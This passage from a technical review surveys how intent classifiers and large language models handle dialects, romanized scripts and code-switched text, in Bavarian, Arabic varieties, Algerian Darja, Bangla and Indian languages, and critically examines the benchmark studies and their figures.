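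*Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) used Gemma-4-31B-IT to label whether chatbots had refused a request, and native speakers checked 320 of the labels in each of several Indian languages. They agreed almost perfectly with Gemma's labels in every language except Telugu, where the reviewer rejected 68. Gemma had labeled all 68 responses as refusals, and the reviewer had not. Four prompts accounted for 46 of these, so a few unusual cases may explain most of the problem. A second LLM, GPT-6 Luna, agreed with Gemma in Telugu as it did in the other languages, so comparing the two models did not reveal the problem.

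*How Reliable is Multilingual LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) tests LLM graders by giving them answers already known to be correct, in many languages, so any rejection is the grader's mistake. Running the same check with correct replies in dialect or romanized text, before relying on a grader, would show how much of a measured gap comes from the grader. With a parallel test set, the tester can also show the grader the standard version of every request, whichever version the chatbot received. The grader then has to read dialect only when the chatbot replies in it, and native speakers can check those replies.

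## Intent classifiers tested on the same requests in standard language and dialect

An intent classifier is simpler to test than a chatbot that writes its own replies, because each request has one correct label. The tester only has to count how often the classifier picks that label, and no grader has to read an answer in dialect.

In most of these tests, researchers train a classifier only on standard-language requests, as developers commonly do, then run it on a test set with each request in both the standard variety and dialect. They call this zero-shot transfer because the classifier has had no labelled dialect examples before the test. *Different Perturbations, Different Mechanisms* (2026), for instance, uses this method to evaluate extra training on altered text.

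Since the classifier and the requests stay the same, the performance gap between standard language and dialect comes from wording and spelling. It estimates the service dialect speakers would get from an assistant built only for the standard variety, but doesn't show how well the same model would do if its training data included dialect.

### German and Bavarian, written and spoken

Blaschke and colleagues tested intent classifiers on Standard German and Bavarian, in writing and in speech. They took about 2,500 training requests from the German part of MASSIVE, a multilingual collection of requests to virtual assistants, and from Speech-MASSIVE, its spoken counterpart. The test sets were 361 MASSIVE requests, in German and in a Bavarian translation, and 412 requests from xSID, a separate collection that translators had produced from English. The two collections use different lists of intents,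 so the researchers mapped MASSIVE's labels onto xSID's and dropped whatever did not fit, which left ten intents.

Because xSID existed only as text, they also made a spoken version, xSID-audio. One native speaker of both German and Bavarian, who had also translated the written Bavarian version, read every request aloud in both. Because the voice and recording setup were the same, the German and Bavarian recordings differ only in the language variety.

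They then compared three setups:

- **Text:** the classifier trains on written German and reads the written test requests.
- **Speech:** the classifier trains on German recordings and works directly from the sound of the test requests.
- **Speech transcribed to text:** a speech recognition program writes down what it hears, and the text classifier reads the result. Voice assistants have traditionally worked this way.

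The four text models were mBERT, mDeBERTa and two sizes of XLM-R, all existing multilingual models introduced between 2018 and 2021. The nine speech models included five sizes of OpenAI's Whisper. Nine speech recognition programs, some of which were also among the speech models, transcribed the recordings. The researchers trained each classifier three times from different random starting points and averaged the results. The table gives each setup's average accuracy in percent. There were no Bavarian recordings of the MASSIVE requests.

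| Setup | MASSIVE, German | MASSIVE, Bavarian | xSID, German | xSID, Bavarian | xSID gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text | 93.1 | 59.7 | 81.8 | 58.8 | 23.0 |
| Speech transcribed to text | 88.3 | – | 77.1 | 52.5 | 24.6 |
| Speech | 83.1 | – | 70.6 | 60.8 | 9.8 |

Every system did worse on Bavarian than on German, by 6.1 to 36.7 points. On xSID, the text classifiers chose the wrong intent for 18% of the German requests and 41% of the Bavarian ones.

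### The gap depends on the test set

The gap between standard language and dialect was 30.6 to 36.7 points on MASSIVE and 6.1 to 29.9 points on xSID. The xSID range includes more systems, because only the four text models could be tested on the Bavarian version of MASSIVE. For those four, the xSID gap was 18.5 to 26.9 points, about ten points smaller on average than the MASSIVE gap.

Nearly all of that difference comes from the German scores. The text models got about 59% of the Bavarian requests right on both tests, but they got 93% of the German ones right on MASSIVE and only 82% on xSID. They had been trained on MASSIVE, so its German test resembled their training data in phrasing and typical requests as well as in language variety. A researcher who used only MASSIVE would report a 33-point gap between German and Bavarian, compared with 23 points for the same classifiers on xSID.

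A Bavarian score of 59% is a weaker result on MASSIVE than on xSID, because a classifier that always chose the most common intent would get 29.1% on MASSIVE and 9.5% on xSID.

The model with the smallest gap between German and Bavarian accuracy, mHuBERT, was also one of the weakest in the study. It got 59.7% of the German xSID requests right and 53.6% of the Bavarian ones, a gap of 6.1 points. Whisper large-v3 had a gap of 10.2 points but scored 82.7% on German and 72.5% on Bavarian, so it would serve Bavarian speakers much better.

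### Why speech models do better on dialect

On the German xSID requests, the larger XLM-R was the best text model, scoring 85.9%, ahead of every speech model. On Bavarian its score fell to 59.0%, and a speech model, Whisper large-v3, did best. Size alone does not explain Whisper's advantage on Bavarian. Whisper small scored 69.2% and the smaller XLM-R 57.0%, although both have just under 90 million parameters (the numbers a model adjusts in training).

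Blaschke and colleagues suggest that the reason is the form of the input. "Is it cold today?" is "Ist es heute kalt?" in German and "Is es heid koid?" in Bavarian. A text model splits *heid* and *koid* into tokens that may have little to do with those of *heute* and *kalt*, while a speech model takes in a continuous signal. Bavarian differs from German mostly in pronunciation, and earlier research found that multilingual speech models represent similar sounds in similar ways, so they can represent a Bavarian word much like its German counterpart.

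They did not test this explanation directly, but one of their comparisons supports it. They compared each speech classifier with systems in which the same speech model transcribed the recordings for a text classifier. On German the two approaches did about equally well, except with the smallest Whisper model. On Bavarian the speech classifier scored 5.6 to 17.9 points higher. Both approaches used the same recordings, so much of the loss seems to occur when the system transcribes the dialect. For example, one transcript of the question about the cold reads "Ist es halt keut?", and *keut* is not a German word.

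Whisper large-v3 had a word error rate of 8% on the German xSID recordings and 67% on the Bavarian ones, even when measured against the Standard German version of the requests. The word error rate counts wrong, missing and extra words as a share of the words in the correct text. But a transcript with many mistakes can still be good enough for choosing an intent. The researchers read the transcripts of 125 German and Bavarian sentences from four of the programs, and these often still contained the words that reveal the intent.

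Transcription can even help if the program writes down standard language when it hears dialect, which is a form of normalization. This worked well for Swiss German in a second experiment, which sorted sentences into ten topics. Whisper large-v3's transcripts had a word error rate of 75% against the Swiss German text but only 24% against the Standard German translation. Text classifiers averaged 54.0% accuracy on written Standard German, 43.7% on written Swiss German and 52.7% on those transcripts, so transcription removed most of the gap. For Bavarian, only the two largest Whisper models improved on the written dialect, by about three points. Transcripts from the smallest Whisper model lowered accuracy by 17 points.

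Text models do better than speech models on Standard German, probably because they receive the words in the spelling they were trained on, while speech models have to identify the words from audio. Speech models that had already been trained to transcribe averaged 74.7% on the German xSID requests, compared with 62.6% for those that had not.

Pretraining matters as well as the form of the input. mBERT, the only text model pretrained on Bavarian, scored 65.0% on the Bavarian xSID requests, six points higher than the next text model and higher than several speech models. Grammar seems to matter less than spelling, since intent classifiers were only somewhat affected in earlier experiments that changed the grammar of German sentences by rule.

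With 412 requests, the margin of error around a score of 65% is about 4.6 points, so the ranking of models with similar scores means little. The average gap of 23 points for text is far too large to be due to chance. The evidence for the advantage of speech is weaker, because one person read all the xSID recordings aloud. Another Bavarian might have a stronger accent, and people speaking spontaneously to an assistant hesitate and start again. *AfriVox* (2026), a test of speech models on African languages and accents, found them less reliable on unscripted speech.

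Blaschke and colleagues excluded large language models because they wanted every model to have trained on exactly the same labelled requests, and nobody outside the companies knows what classification examples an LLM has already learned from. Their results therefore apply better to the classifiers inside many existing assistants than to an LLM told to choose an intent from a list.

### Several translators, several Bavarians

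Bavarian has no fixed spelling and so no single correct translation, which means that a test translated by one person measures how well a classifier handles that person's Bavarian. *Improving Dialectal Slot and Intent Detection with Auxiliary Tasks* (2025) adds a second Central Bavarian translation, from Munich, to the existing dialect versions of xSID. The translator worked directly from English without looking at the German or the other Bavarian versions. As expected, the new version's words and letters were closest to those of the other Central Bavarian version. Having both lets testers see how much a score depends on who wrote the dialect. For Norwegian, another team had eight people who regularly write in their own dialects translate the xSID sentences.

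The classifiers in the Munich study were trained on xSID's 44,000 English requests because the collection has no comparable German training data. Their Bavarian scores therefore need to be compared with their Standard German scores as well as their English ones.

The study also covers slot filling, with 33 types of detail to find, alongside 16 intents. The intent labels carry over from English unchanged, because a request to set a reminder has the same intent in any dialect. The slots belong to particular words, so the translator had to mark them again. In the request about Stephanie, the English verb "call" comes before her name, while both German and Bavarian put the verb at the end of the sentence, after "Tuesday". A classifier that learned slots from English has to find the same details in a different order and, in Bavarian, in unfamiliar spelling.

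### Arabic requests about banking and migration

An Arabic dataset gives some idea of how well classifiers work when their training data does include dialect. ArBanking77 is an Arabic adaptation of an English collection of 13,083 banking questions, each with one of 77 labels such as "card arrival" or "exchange rate". According to *Arabic Financial NLP* (2026), its makers localized and expanded the English questions instead of translating them literally, which produced 31,404 questions in Modern Standard Arabic and Palestinian Arabic. A classifier they trained on both varieties had an F1 score of 92% for Standard Arabic and 90% for Palestinian, according to Birzeit University's *ArBanking77* page.

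The two-point gap between Palestinian and Standard Arabic is much smaller than the German gaps, even though the Arabic classifier had to choose among 77 intents instead of ten. Part of the reason may be that it had several times as much training data and started from a model made specifically for Arabic. Dialect spelling evidently does not make a request hard to classify once a model has enough labelled examples of it.

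Few dialects have 10,000 labelled banking questions, though. A 2024 competition called AraFinNLP tested classifiers on dialects missing from the training data it supplied. Teams received Standard Arabic and Palestinian questions for training, and the test added Moroccan, Saudi and Tunisian ones. The best of the eleven teams reached an F1 score of 87.7%. One team scored 94.7% on Palestinian questions set aside for checking, but 78.7% on the official test.

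The drop could come from the unseen dialects, but the single score covers all five varieties, so it cannot confirm this. The test data also had faults. Fares and Touileb (2024), whose system came third with 87.1%, report annotation errors and problematic translations in the dataset in *BabelBot at AraFinNLP2024*.

In *Enhancing Dialectal Arabic Intent Detection through Cross-Dialect Multilingual Input Augmentation*, Hossain, Shammary and colleagues (2025) machine-translated each dialect message into Standard Arabic and English to help the classifier. They gave it one, two or all three versions, with a separate language model processing each. On Palestinian banking questions, accuracy was 87.7% with dialect alone, 89.3% with Standard Arabic added and 93.5% with English as well. On Tunisian messages about illegal migration, the corresponding figures were 43.3%, 84.3% and 94.0%.

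There are several reasons to doubt that the striking Tunisian result measures a dialect problem. GPT-4 wrote the 2,000 messages and a native speaker of Tunisian checked them, so no migrant or would-be migrant typed any of them. The labels "non-intent", "weak intent" and "strong intent" describe how firmly a message expresses an intention, not requests that an assistant could carry out.

The dialect-only classifier had an average recall of 43%, compared with 33% for a classifier that gives every message the same one of the three labels. This suggests that it learned very little from its 1,398 training messages. Adding translations also added whole language models to the classifier, so the gain may partly come from a larger system. The Palestinian gain of 5.8 points is more believable. Neither experiment includes the same messages written by people in Standard Arabic, so neither measures a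 gap between Standard Arabic and dialect.

### Algerian Arabic in two scripts

Algerians write their dialect, Darja, in Arabic letters or in Latin letters (Arabizi), and they mix in a lot of French. *DziriBOT* (Bechiri and Lanasri, 2026) gives the example "nheb nactivi roaming" ("I want to activate roaming") and lists four ways customers write the word for a bill: *facture*, *factoura*, *fattra* and *bill*. Bechiri and Lanasri built a telecom chatbot and collected real customer questions for it, 8,178 in Arabic script and 7,259 in Latin script, sorted into 69 intents.

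Bechiri and Lanasri trained and tested separate classifiers for each script. The most accurate one started from DziriBERT, a language model pretrained on about a million Algerian tweets. It scored 87.4% on Arabic script and 92.0% on Latin script, though one might expect romanized text to score lower. They attribute the difference to short vowels, which Arabic script normally leaves out, so different words can look the same. People who type in Latin letters usually write the vowels down.

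Their data can't confirm this, because the two test sets contain different questions, and the Latin-script ones may have been easier. The sets had roughly 820 and 730 questions, which gives the 4.6-point difference a margin of error of about three points, so it is probably not due to chance. But the difference almost disappears with the other classifier they tested on both scripts, a smaller system from the chatbot toolkit Rasa, which scored 87.0% on Arabic script and 87.7% on Latin. When the researchers gave all 69 intents equal weight, however rare, Rasa did slightly worse on Latin script, with an average F1 of 83.9% against 84.5%.

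All these scores may also be somewhat too high. Half of the intents originally had fewer than ten examples, so the researchers added paraphrases, versions with synonyms swapped in, and questions translated into French and back. They describe doing this before they set aside a tenth of the data for testing. If so, a test question could be a reworded copy of one the classifier was trained on.

Pretraining on the dialect helped here, as it did in Bavarian. AraBERT, which has the same architecture as DziriBERT but learned from 70 million mostly formal sentences, scored 83.5% on Arabic script, about four points below DziriBERT. A much simpler method, which counts sequences of three or four letters, reached 79.2%, compared with 65.7% for a classifier of the same type that used vectors from a general multilingual model. The researchers think counting letter sequences worked better because a few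 words, such as *recharge*, *crédit* and *forfait* (a phone plan), are enough to identify the intent of many telecom questions, and short letter sequences still match when spelling is inconsistent.

DziriBERT was the most accurate classifier, but the study recommends Rasa for real use. On an ordinary processor, Rasa classified a message in less than a tenth of a second, while DziriBERT took two to three seconds. Rasa was about four points less accurate on messages in Latin script and less than one point less accurate on messages in Arabic script. The study shows that a chatbot can serve a dialect well in both scripts when a company collects the data, but it doesn't show how that service compares with what Standard Arabic writers get, because it didn't test Standard Arabic.

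### Gaps between languages

Some studies compare English with entirely different languages, such as Yoruba, so the gaps they find are between languages, not dialects. If an assistant also does worse on a regional form of Yoruba than on the standard form, that is a dialect gap on top of the language gap. The distinction matters because many dialect speakers can switch to a standard variety that the assistant handles better, even if they would rather not, while someone whose whole language is handled badly has to switch to another language.

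*INJONGO* (Yu and colleagues, 2025) measured the gap between languages using requests about banking, travel, home and dining written by native speakers of 16 African languages. GPT-4o chose the right intent for an average of 70.6% of requests in those languages and about 81% in English. Fine-tuned classifiers did about as well as GPT-4o in English and better in the African languages. GPT-4o was far worse at slot filling, with an average F1 score of 26 out of 100. An assistant with these abilities would usually recognize that a customer wants to send money, but would often get the amount or the recipient wrong.

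An average over 16 languages hides most of the variation among them. *AfriqueLLM* (2026) ran newer open models on the same benchmark, with five worked examples in each prompt. The 12-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 3 scored 85.8% in English, 90.5% in Swahili, 85.0% in Hausa, 47.8% in Twi, 36.2% in Wolof and 16.0% in Ewe. Its average for the 16 African languages is 64.2% (the published average of 65.4% includes English). The gap between Swahili and Ewe is more than three times the gap between English and the African-language average.

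*African Languages AI Safety Readiness Report* (2026) covers seven tasks, including intent classification, in 14 African languages. Every model, including GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.0, did better on average in English than in the African languages. In sorting texts by topic, however, Gemini 2.0 did about as well in Swahili, Zulu, Kinyarwanda and Amharic as in English.

The closest evidence on LLMs and dialect concerns single words. *Meenz bleibt Meenz, but Large Language Models Do Not Speak Its Dialect* (2026) tested whether models could define words from the dialect of Mainz, a city in western Germany. They got 4.2% right on average, and the best, Llama-3.3 70B, got 6.3%. The same models defined 86.9% of English words correctly. Because the baseline is English and not Standard German, this difference again combines the gap between languages with the gap between standard and dialect. Defining a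 rare word is also harder than choosing an intent, where the rest of the sentence and the list of options give clues. The scores suggest that a very capable model can know almost nothing of a local vocabulary, and that the larger models of that generation were hardly better than the small ones.

GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.0, Gemma 3 and Llama-3.3 all came out in 2024 or early 2025, several generations before the strongest models of late 2026, so their scores in languages they handle less well are likely to be out of date. But many companies run small or older models to save money, and the figures may still be about right for their customers.

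### What translated requests and fixed labels leave out

Most of the requests in these tests began as English sentences. Translators for xSID had to leave names unchanged and reproduce the original's grammatical mistakes, so the Bavarian version contains mistakes that English speakers made. A Bavarian asking for the weather would make different mistakes and mention different places, and might phrase the request in another way. When researchers translated MASSIVE into Bavarian, they also asked Bavarian speakers to make up their own requests to get closer to real use, though these still had to match xSID's intents. Yu and colleagues also had native speakers write the requests, and found that examples drawn from African life worked better than Western ones for transferring a classifier's skills from English.

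Tests with a fixed list of labels leave out some requests that real users make. When Blaschke and colleagues matched the two German collections, they lost 88 of the 500 xSID test requests because these had no counterpart. Bechiri and Lanasri found that their telecom chatbot would need 85 intents for a single line of ten phone plans, including ten each for prices, activation and data allowances, and 45 for comparing any two plans. Prices and terms also change every month, so they send questions that fit no intent to a second system, which searches company documents and has an LLM write the answer.

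A test that includes only requests matching an intent on the classifier's list doesn't measure how the classifier handles dialect requests that match none. It might correctly fall back, or it might assign the request to the nearest intent and act on it. Accuracy also doesn't measure how often a chatbot falls back on requests that are on the list, so it might still have answered "I did not understand" to some of the 59% of Bavarian requests that text classifiers got right.

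Even a request that fits the list can be impossible to label from the message alone. *Arabic Financial NLP* points out that a question about a card may not reveal whether the card is new, renewed or a replacement. A bank employee would ask, but the dataset gives each message one label and does not allow follow-up questions. The labels also do not show how common each problem is among real customers, so the 90% F1 score for Palestinian Arabic does not predict how many Palestinian customers a bank would serve correctly. If half of them wrote in about lost cards, the result would depend heavily on how well the classifier handled that intent.

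## Experiments that change only the script or the language mix

A Bavarian request differs from its Standard German counterpart in spelling, vocabulary and grammar at once, so a tester can't tell which difference caused a wrong answer. To find out, the tester can take messages with known right answers and change one feature of each, such as the script, while keeping the content the same. If the score drops, the changed feature caused the drop. As with other parallel test sets, the rewritten messages are less realistic than those users write themselves.

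In an early example, *Exploring the Robustness of Task-oriented Dialogue Systems for Colloquial German Varieties* (2024), Artemova, Blaschke and Plank wrote rules that give Standard German requests colloquial grammar, and compared six classifiers on both versions. Intent accuracy fell by about 5 points on average, but the F1 score for slot filling fell by about 21. A single word often reveals a request's intent, and that word stays the same when the grammar changes. Slot filling depends on identifying exactly which words belong to a detail, so it is affected more when the words around them change. Multi-VALUE similarly rewrites standard English into the grammar of other English dialects, and the experiments below change script or language mix in the same way.

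### Bangla dialects in two scripts

South Asians who write a regional dialect of Bangla online mostly type it in Latin letters. In *5-DIALECTS-BN*, Jawad, Jim and colleagues (2026) measured how much this disadvantages them. They collected 6,000 sentences in five dialects of Bangladesh, mostly from YouTube comments and Facebook groups. Each sentence comes in Bangla script and in Latin letters, with translations into Standard Bangla and English and a label marking it as opinion or fact. The romanized versions follow Avro, a convention for typing Bangla by sound.

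Seven LLMs then translated about 600 of the sentences into English, a sixth of them in Standard Bangla. The table gives their BLEU scores, which run from 0 to 100 and measure how many short word sequences a translation shares with a human one. The models translated directly for the first two columns of scores and worked through eight steps before answering for the last two.

| Model | Direct, native script | Direct, romanized | Step by step, native script | Step by step, romanized |
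|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 46.4 | 40.1 | 38.2 | 39.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 42.5 | 26.9 | 33.6 | 33.2 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 38.4 | 26.4 | 26.3 | 26.8 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 38.0 | 24.6 | 25.4 | 32.5 |
| Gemma-4-4B | 31.9 | 21.1 | 24.0 | 24.5 |
| Mistral-7B | 16.2 | 7.8 | 9.9 | 11.6 |
| Qwen-3-4B | 0.2 | 0.0 | 11.3 | 6.4 |

When translating directly, every model did worse on romanized text than on native script. Gemini lost 6 points, about a seventh of its score, while Claude Haiku lost 13, about a third. Qwen's near-zero scores don't measure how well it handles Bangla, because 91% of its direct replies were not in the required format. The gap remained when the models were given 36 worked examples, with Gemini scoring 44.9 on native script and 36.5 on romanized text.

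The loss depends heavily on the task. When the models only had to decide whether a sentence was an opinion or a fact, five of them lost between 0.5 and 5.4 points of F1 on romanized text, and the two weakest gained slightly. Rewriting the dialect in Standard Bangla was harder. Jawad and colleagues scored this task with chrF++, which mainly compares sequences of letters and so suits a language with variable spelling. On romanized text, Gemini fell from 71.4 to 64.9 and Claude Haiku from 57.1 to 45.5. Copying the dialect sentence unchanged scores 39.7, only 5.8 points below Haiku's romanized result. Classifying a user's intent is more like labeling opinions, while acting on the details of a message is more like translation.

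Jawad and colleagues conclude that models do worse on romanized text across all models, tasks and methods, but their own results contradict this. With the step-by-step method, five of the seven models got higher BLEU scores on romanized text than on native script, and Claude Haiku scored 7 points higher. One possible reason is that the third of the eight steps has the model write the sentence in Latin letters, so a model that starts from Bangla script also ends up working with romanized text. The paper also scores translations with a program trained to imitate human ratings. On that measure, native script did better in all 19 combinations of model and method scored, out of 25 in the full design.

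The experiment controls the script but not the dialect. In one set of results, Gemini scored 58.5 on sentences from Rangpur, 30.7 on those from Chittagong and 49.1 on Standard Bangla. The sentences in each group are largely different, so these scores don't show that Gemini understands the Rangpur dialect better than Standard Bangla. Chittagong's low score probably does reflect the dialect, since it is the furthest of the five from Standard Bangla and was the hardest in several of the other tests.

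Gemini had another kind of advantage because an earlier Gemini model drafted the English reference translations, and the annotators edited only 41% of the drafts. Two people translated 100 sentences from scratch, and the results closely matched the published references, so the effect may be small. It could still raise Gemini's scores in both scripts relative to the other models.

### Lost information or unfamiliar spelling?

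Jawad and colleagues give two main reasons for the loss. One is that Latin spelling merges letters that Bangla keeps apart. Avro spelling, as they use it, writes short and long *i* the same way, and does the same with several kinds of *n*. So দিন ("day") and দীন ("poor") both become *din*, and the model must use the rest of the sentence to work out which word the writer meant.

To test whether the script itself lowered the scores, Jawad and colleagues converted the romanized sentences back into Bangla script by fixed rules and ran the translation again. The scores did not recover. Gemini's chrF++ was 62.1 on the original sentences, 57.8 on the romanized ones and 55.6 on the converted ones. The rules got 14 to 21% of the characters wrong and reproduced at most one sentence in seven exactly. Jawad and colleagues infer that romanization permanently destroys information.

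The experiment shows only that a mechanical converter cannot undo romanization and that Bangla text full of wrong letters is also hard to read. A person who knows the dialect would work out most of the ambiguous words from context. Models differ in how well they do this, since Claude Haiku lost twice as many BLEU points as Gemini on the same sentences.

Another of their comparisons suggests that unfamiliar spelling matters more than lost information. They repeated the test with ITRANS and ISO 15919, two other ways of writing Bangla in Latin letters, which use capitals or accents to distinguish most of the letters that Avro spelling merges. If lost information were the main problem, models should have done better with these schemes. Gemini lost 4.6 points of chrF++ with Avro, 8.9 with ITRANS and 4.2 with ISO 15919. GPT-4o-mini lost 7.0 with Avro, 21.7 with ITRANS and 20.1 with ISO 15919, and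 Mistral showed the same pattern. Hardly anyone types messages in ITRANS or ISO 15919, so models have had little chance to learn them.

The other reason Jawad and colleagues give is that romanized words break into fragments. Romanized Bangla takes fewer tokens overall, as in the GPT-4 counts. Llama-3.1-8B uses 1.25 tokens per character for Bangla script and 0.40 for Latin letters. But the script gap was larger for sentences whose romanized version needed relatively many tokens, and they read this as a sign that words were splitting in unusual places. They found the pattern in four models they had given extra training, and those results also have problems.

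Jawad and colleagues did the extra training with LoRA, which adjusts a small set of added weights and leaves the rest of the model unchanged. With 160 examples per dialect, Mistral-7B's score rose from 16.2 to 73.6 BLEU in native script, far above Gemini's, and reached 61.6 on romanized text. One of their sample translations casts doubt on these scores. A Rangpur sentence says that the writer likes mango juice (আমের জুস), but the reference translation mistakenly reads "I love my orange juice". The trained model produced the same English sentence word for word. A model that had only learned to translate would be unlikely to make exactly the same mistake. The answer may have been in the training data, because the collection contains some sentences in more than one dialect and its makers removed duplicates only within each dialect.

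In the published figures, all four models score exactly 12.0 BLEU points lower on romanized text than on native script after extra training. In the opinion task with worked examples, all seven models score exactly 2.0 points lower. Separate measurements of different models would almost never give identical gaps, so the tables may contain an error. The direct translation scores vary from model to model, as expected, and are the safer evidence.

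### Romanized text mixed with English

Many South Asian messages are both romanized and code-switched, and Das and colleagues tested the two together. They started with 700 English test items, 100 from each of seven tasks including school mathematics, sentiment and recognizing toxic text. They rewrote every item in romanized Hindi, Bengali, Gujarati and Tamil mixed with English, at three levels of mixing that they call 25%, 50% and 75%. They ran the resulting 8,400 items on 19 models.

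| Model | English | 25% | 50% | 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 68.7 | 63.4 | 61.9 | 61.2 |
| Sarvam-30B | 64.2 | 59.8 | 57.3 | 56.1 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 61.4 | 56.2 | 54.8 | 54.1 |
| LLaMA-3.1-70B | 54.6 | 51.5 | 50.6 | 50.5 |
| Mistral-3B | 37.2 | 24.8 | 22.1 | 19.7 |

The figures are average accuracy in percent. Even the 2026 models Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash scored about 7 points lower at the highest level of mixing than in English, as did Sarvam-30B, a model built for Indian languages. Most of the loss comes with the lightest mixing, although Das and colleagues describe a severe decline as mixing increases. Claude lost 5.3 points at the lightest level and only 2.2 more by the heaviest. The levels are also closer together than a reader would expect from their names, with average code-mixing indexes of 0.25, 0.29 and 0.36 on a scale from 0 to 1.

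The comparison is always with English, so the script and the language mix change at the same time. The test therefore cannot show how much of Claude's drop in score comes from Latin spelling, from switching languages, or from Claude being weaker in Hindi or Gujarati to begin with. Three models, Mistral-7B, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3.5-9B, have identical scores at every level, which is almost certainly a copying error. Some weak models, including Qwen3-14B, did slightly better on mixed text than on English.

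Das and colleagues also told the models to answer in the language and script of the message, and counted how often they answered mainly in English anyway. Claude did so for 36% of the mixed messages, Gemini for 45% and LLaMA-3.1-70B for about 98%. Airavata, a much less accurate model built for Hindi, did so for only 17%. Putting three mixed examples in the prompt raised accuracy by 7 to 8% and reduced the English replies, but the accuracy gap with English stayed about the same.

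How well models write romanized replies also depends on the language. In the romanization test by Sharma and colleagues, the content and the script stayed the same and only the language varied. Gemini 2.5-flash used native-script letters in 8 of its 142 Hindi replies, 19 of its Kannada replies and 24 of its Telugu replies. Sometimes the letters came from the wrong script, as when a Russian word appeared in a Telugu reply. Qwen3.5-35B returned the English text unchanged for 3 Hindi, 16 Telugu and 19 Kannada replies. It was also the only model to get stuck repeating the same words, which it did 13 times.

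BERTScore, a metric that matches the words of two texts using vectors from a language model, gave high scores to Qwen's English replies, as BGE-M3 did. Its scores for Qwen had a correlation of 0.955 with the amount of English left in the replies. Native speakers also objected to problems that similarity scores do not detect. Gemini's Hindi used Sanskrit-derived words too formal for a casual message, and many replies inserted Indian words into English sentence structure. Only one person judged each language, so the ratings are better evidence of what can go wrong than of how often it does.

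### Foreign words in English and English words in other languages

The studies of code-switching in this section mostly keep each language in its usual script, which removes the spelling problem. In *Lost in the Mix* (June 2025), Mohamed, Zhang and colleagues used Claude 3.5 Sonnet to replace words in three existing tests: Belebele (questions about short passages), MMLU (general knowledge) and XNLI (whether one sentence follows from another). In one version, the model replaced the nouns in English text with Arabic, German, French or Chinese ones wherever the grammar of both languages allowed. In another, it replaced nouns in those four languages with English ones.

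The eight models, including Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, were all open and released before 2025. The table shows their percentage accuracy with Arabic, averaged over the three tests.

| Model | English | English with Arabic nouns | Arabic with English nouns | Arabic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 70B | 70 | 66 | 66 | 61 |
| Qwen 72B | 69 | 65 | 66 | 63 |
| Mistral 7B | 57 | 47 | 48 | 35 |

Arabic nouns made English text harder for all three models, while English nouns made Arabic text easier. Mistral scored 13 points higher on Arabic with English nouns than on plain Arabic. The gain shrinks when a model already handles the main language well. ALLaM, a model trained especially for Arabic, rose only from 51 to 52. The two largest models did no better on German or French with English nouns than without, and Qwen 7B lost a point in Chinese.

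Mohamed and colleagues expected that replacing words at random would lower scores more than grammatical replacements did, but when they replaced about 20% of the words at random, the losses were about the same. Llama 70B scored 67 or 68 in every language, slightly higher than with the grammatical replacements. Llama 3B did worse with random German words, scoring 43 against 47 with the grammatical replacements. The comparison is flawed because the two methods may not replace the same number of words. Nouns also carry much of a sentence's meaning, while random replacements include words like "the", which a reader can easily do without.

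Telling a model that the text mixes English with another language helped some models and harmed others. With this instruction, Qwen 72B scored 70 to 72, higher than it scored on the original English tests without the instruction. Llama 70B fell from 67 to 50 on English with Chinese nouns. A company that adds such a line to its chatbot's instructions therefore has to test it on the model it uses.

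### Which mixes people find natural

The noun replacements in *Lost in the Mix* follow grammatical rules, but people may still not talk that way. Winata and colleagues checked for this problem in CodeMixQA, their set of mixed-language questions. They had GPT-5.2 mix 1,000 English factual questions, which are hard even for strong models, separately with each of twelve languages, including Hindi, Korean, Spanish and Toba Batak, a language of Indonesia. It used four methods: switching words at random, writing whatever sounded natural, keeping English grammar, and keeping the other language's grammar.

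Winata and colleagues tested eleven models. The strongest, GPT-4.1, scored 40.1 on the English questions and averaged 36.8 on the mixed ones, while GPT-OSS-120B dropped from 28.3 to 22.2. They put the average drop at about 11% of the score. Across all the models, the four ways of mixing scored between 14.4 and 14.9, compared with 16.9 for English. Random switching (14.5) scored about the same as switching meant to sound natural (14.6).

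Native speakers, however, rated questions with the other language's grammar most natural, at 3.9 out of 5, and those with English grammar least natural, at 3.0. The models did best on the questions with English grammar and worst on those with the other language's, but their scores differed by only half a point, so this is weak evidence that the most natural mix is the hardest. Still, it goes against the idea that models would do better if testers used more natural text.

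For Hindi, Bengali, Marathi and Urdu, GPT-5.2 also made a romanized version of every question. GPT-4.1's scores on the two scripts differed by less than a point in each language. GPT-OSS-120B lost 4 to 5 points on romanized Bengali and Marathi, about 2 on Hindi and none on Urdu. Gemma 3 12B did slightly better on romanized text in three of the four languages. The romanization penalty is much less consistent here than in the Bangla experiment. This may be partly because much of each question's content is in English words, which look the same in both versions. GPT-5.2's romanized spelling was probably also tidier than what people type.

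### The baseline decides whether mixing looks harmful

Winata and colleagues used only the English questions as a baseline, which leaves out questions written entirely in Korean or Hindi. Park, Yoon and colleagues (2026), in *Code-Switching Reveals Language Anchoring in Multilingual LLMs*, added the missing version. They had an LLM translate the English questions completely into nine of the languages and gave ten open models each question in four forms. For Korean, one question might appear as:

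- **English:** "Who wrote Pride and Prejudice?"
- **English grammar with Korean words:** "Who wrote 오만과 편견?"
- **Korean grammar with English words:** "누가 Pride and Prejudice를 썼나요?"
- **Korean:** the whole question, including the title, in Korean.

Averaged over the models and languages, the F1 scores were 14.8 for English, 11.3 for the mix with English grammar, 8.7 for the mix with the other language's grammar, and 6.7 for the other language alone. The mix with English grammar scored 3.5 points below English and 4.6 above the other language, while the mix with the other language's grammar scored about 6 points below English and 2 above the other language.

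The mix with English grammar beat the other language alone in all ten models. The mix with the other language's grammar beat it in seven. The three exceptions were Qwen models, such as Qwen3.5-27B, which scored 10.4 on this mix and 11.8 on questions entirely in the other language. So for most models, code-switching gets a bilingual person worse service than an English speaker gets, but better service than they would get using only their other language. The second comparison is the relevant one for someone deciding how to phrase a question, though a developer asking whether bilingual users get equal service can fairly use English as the baseline.

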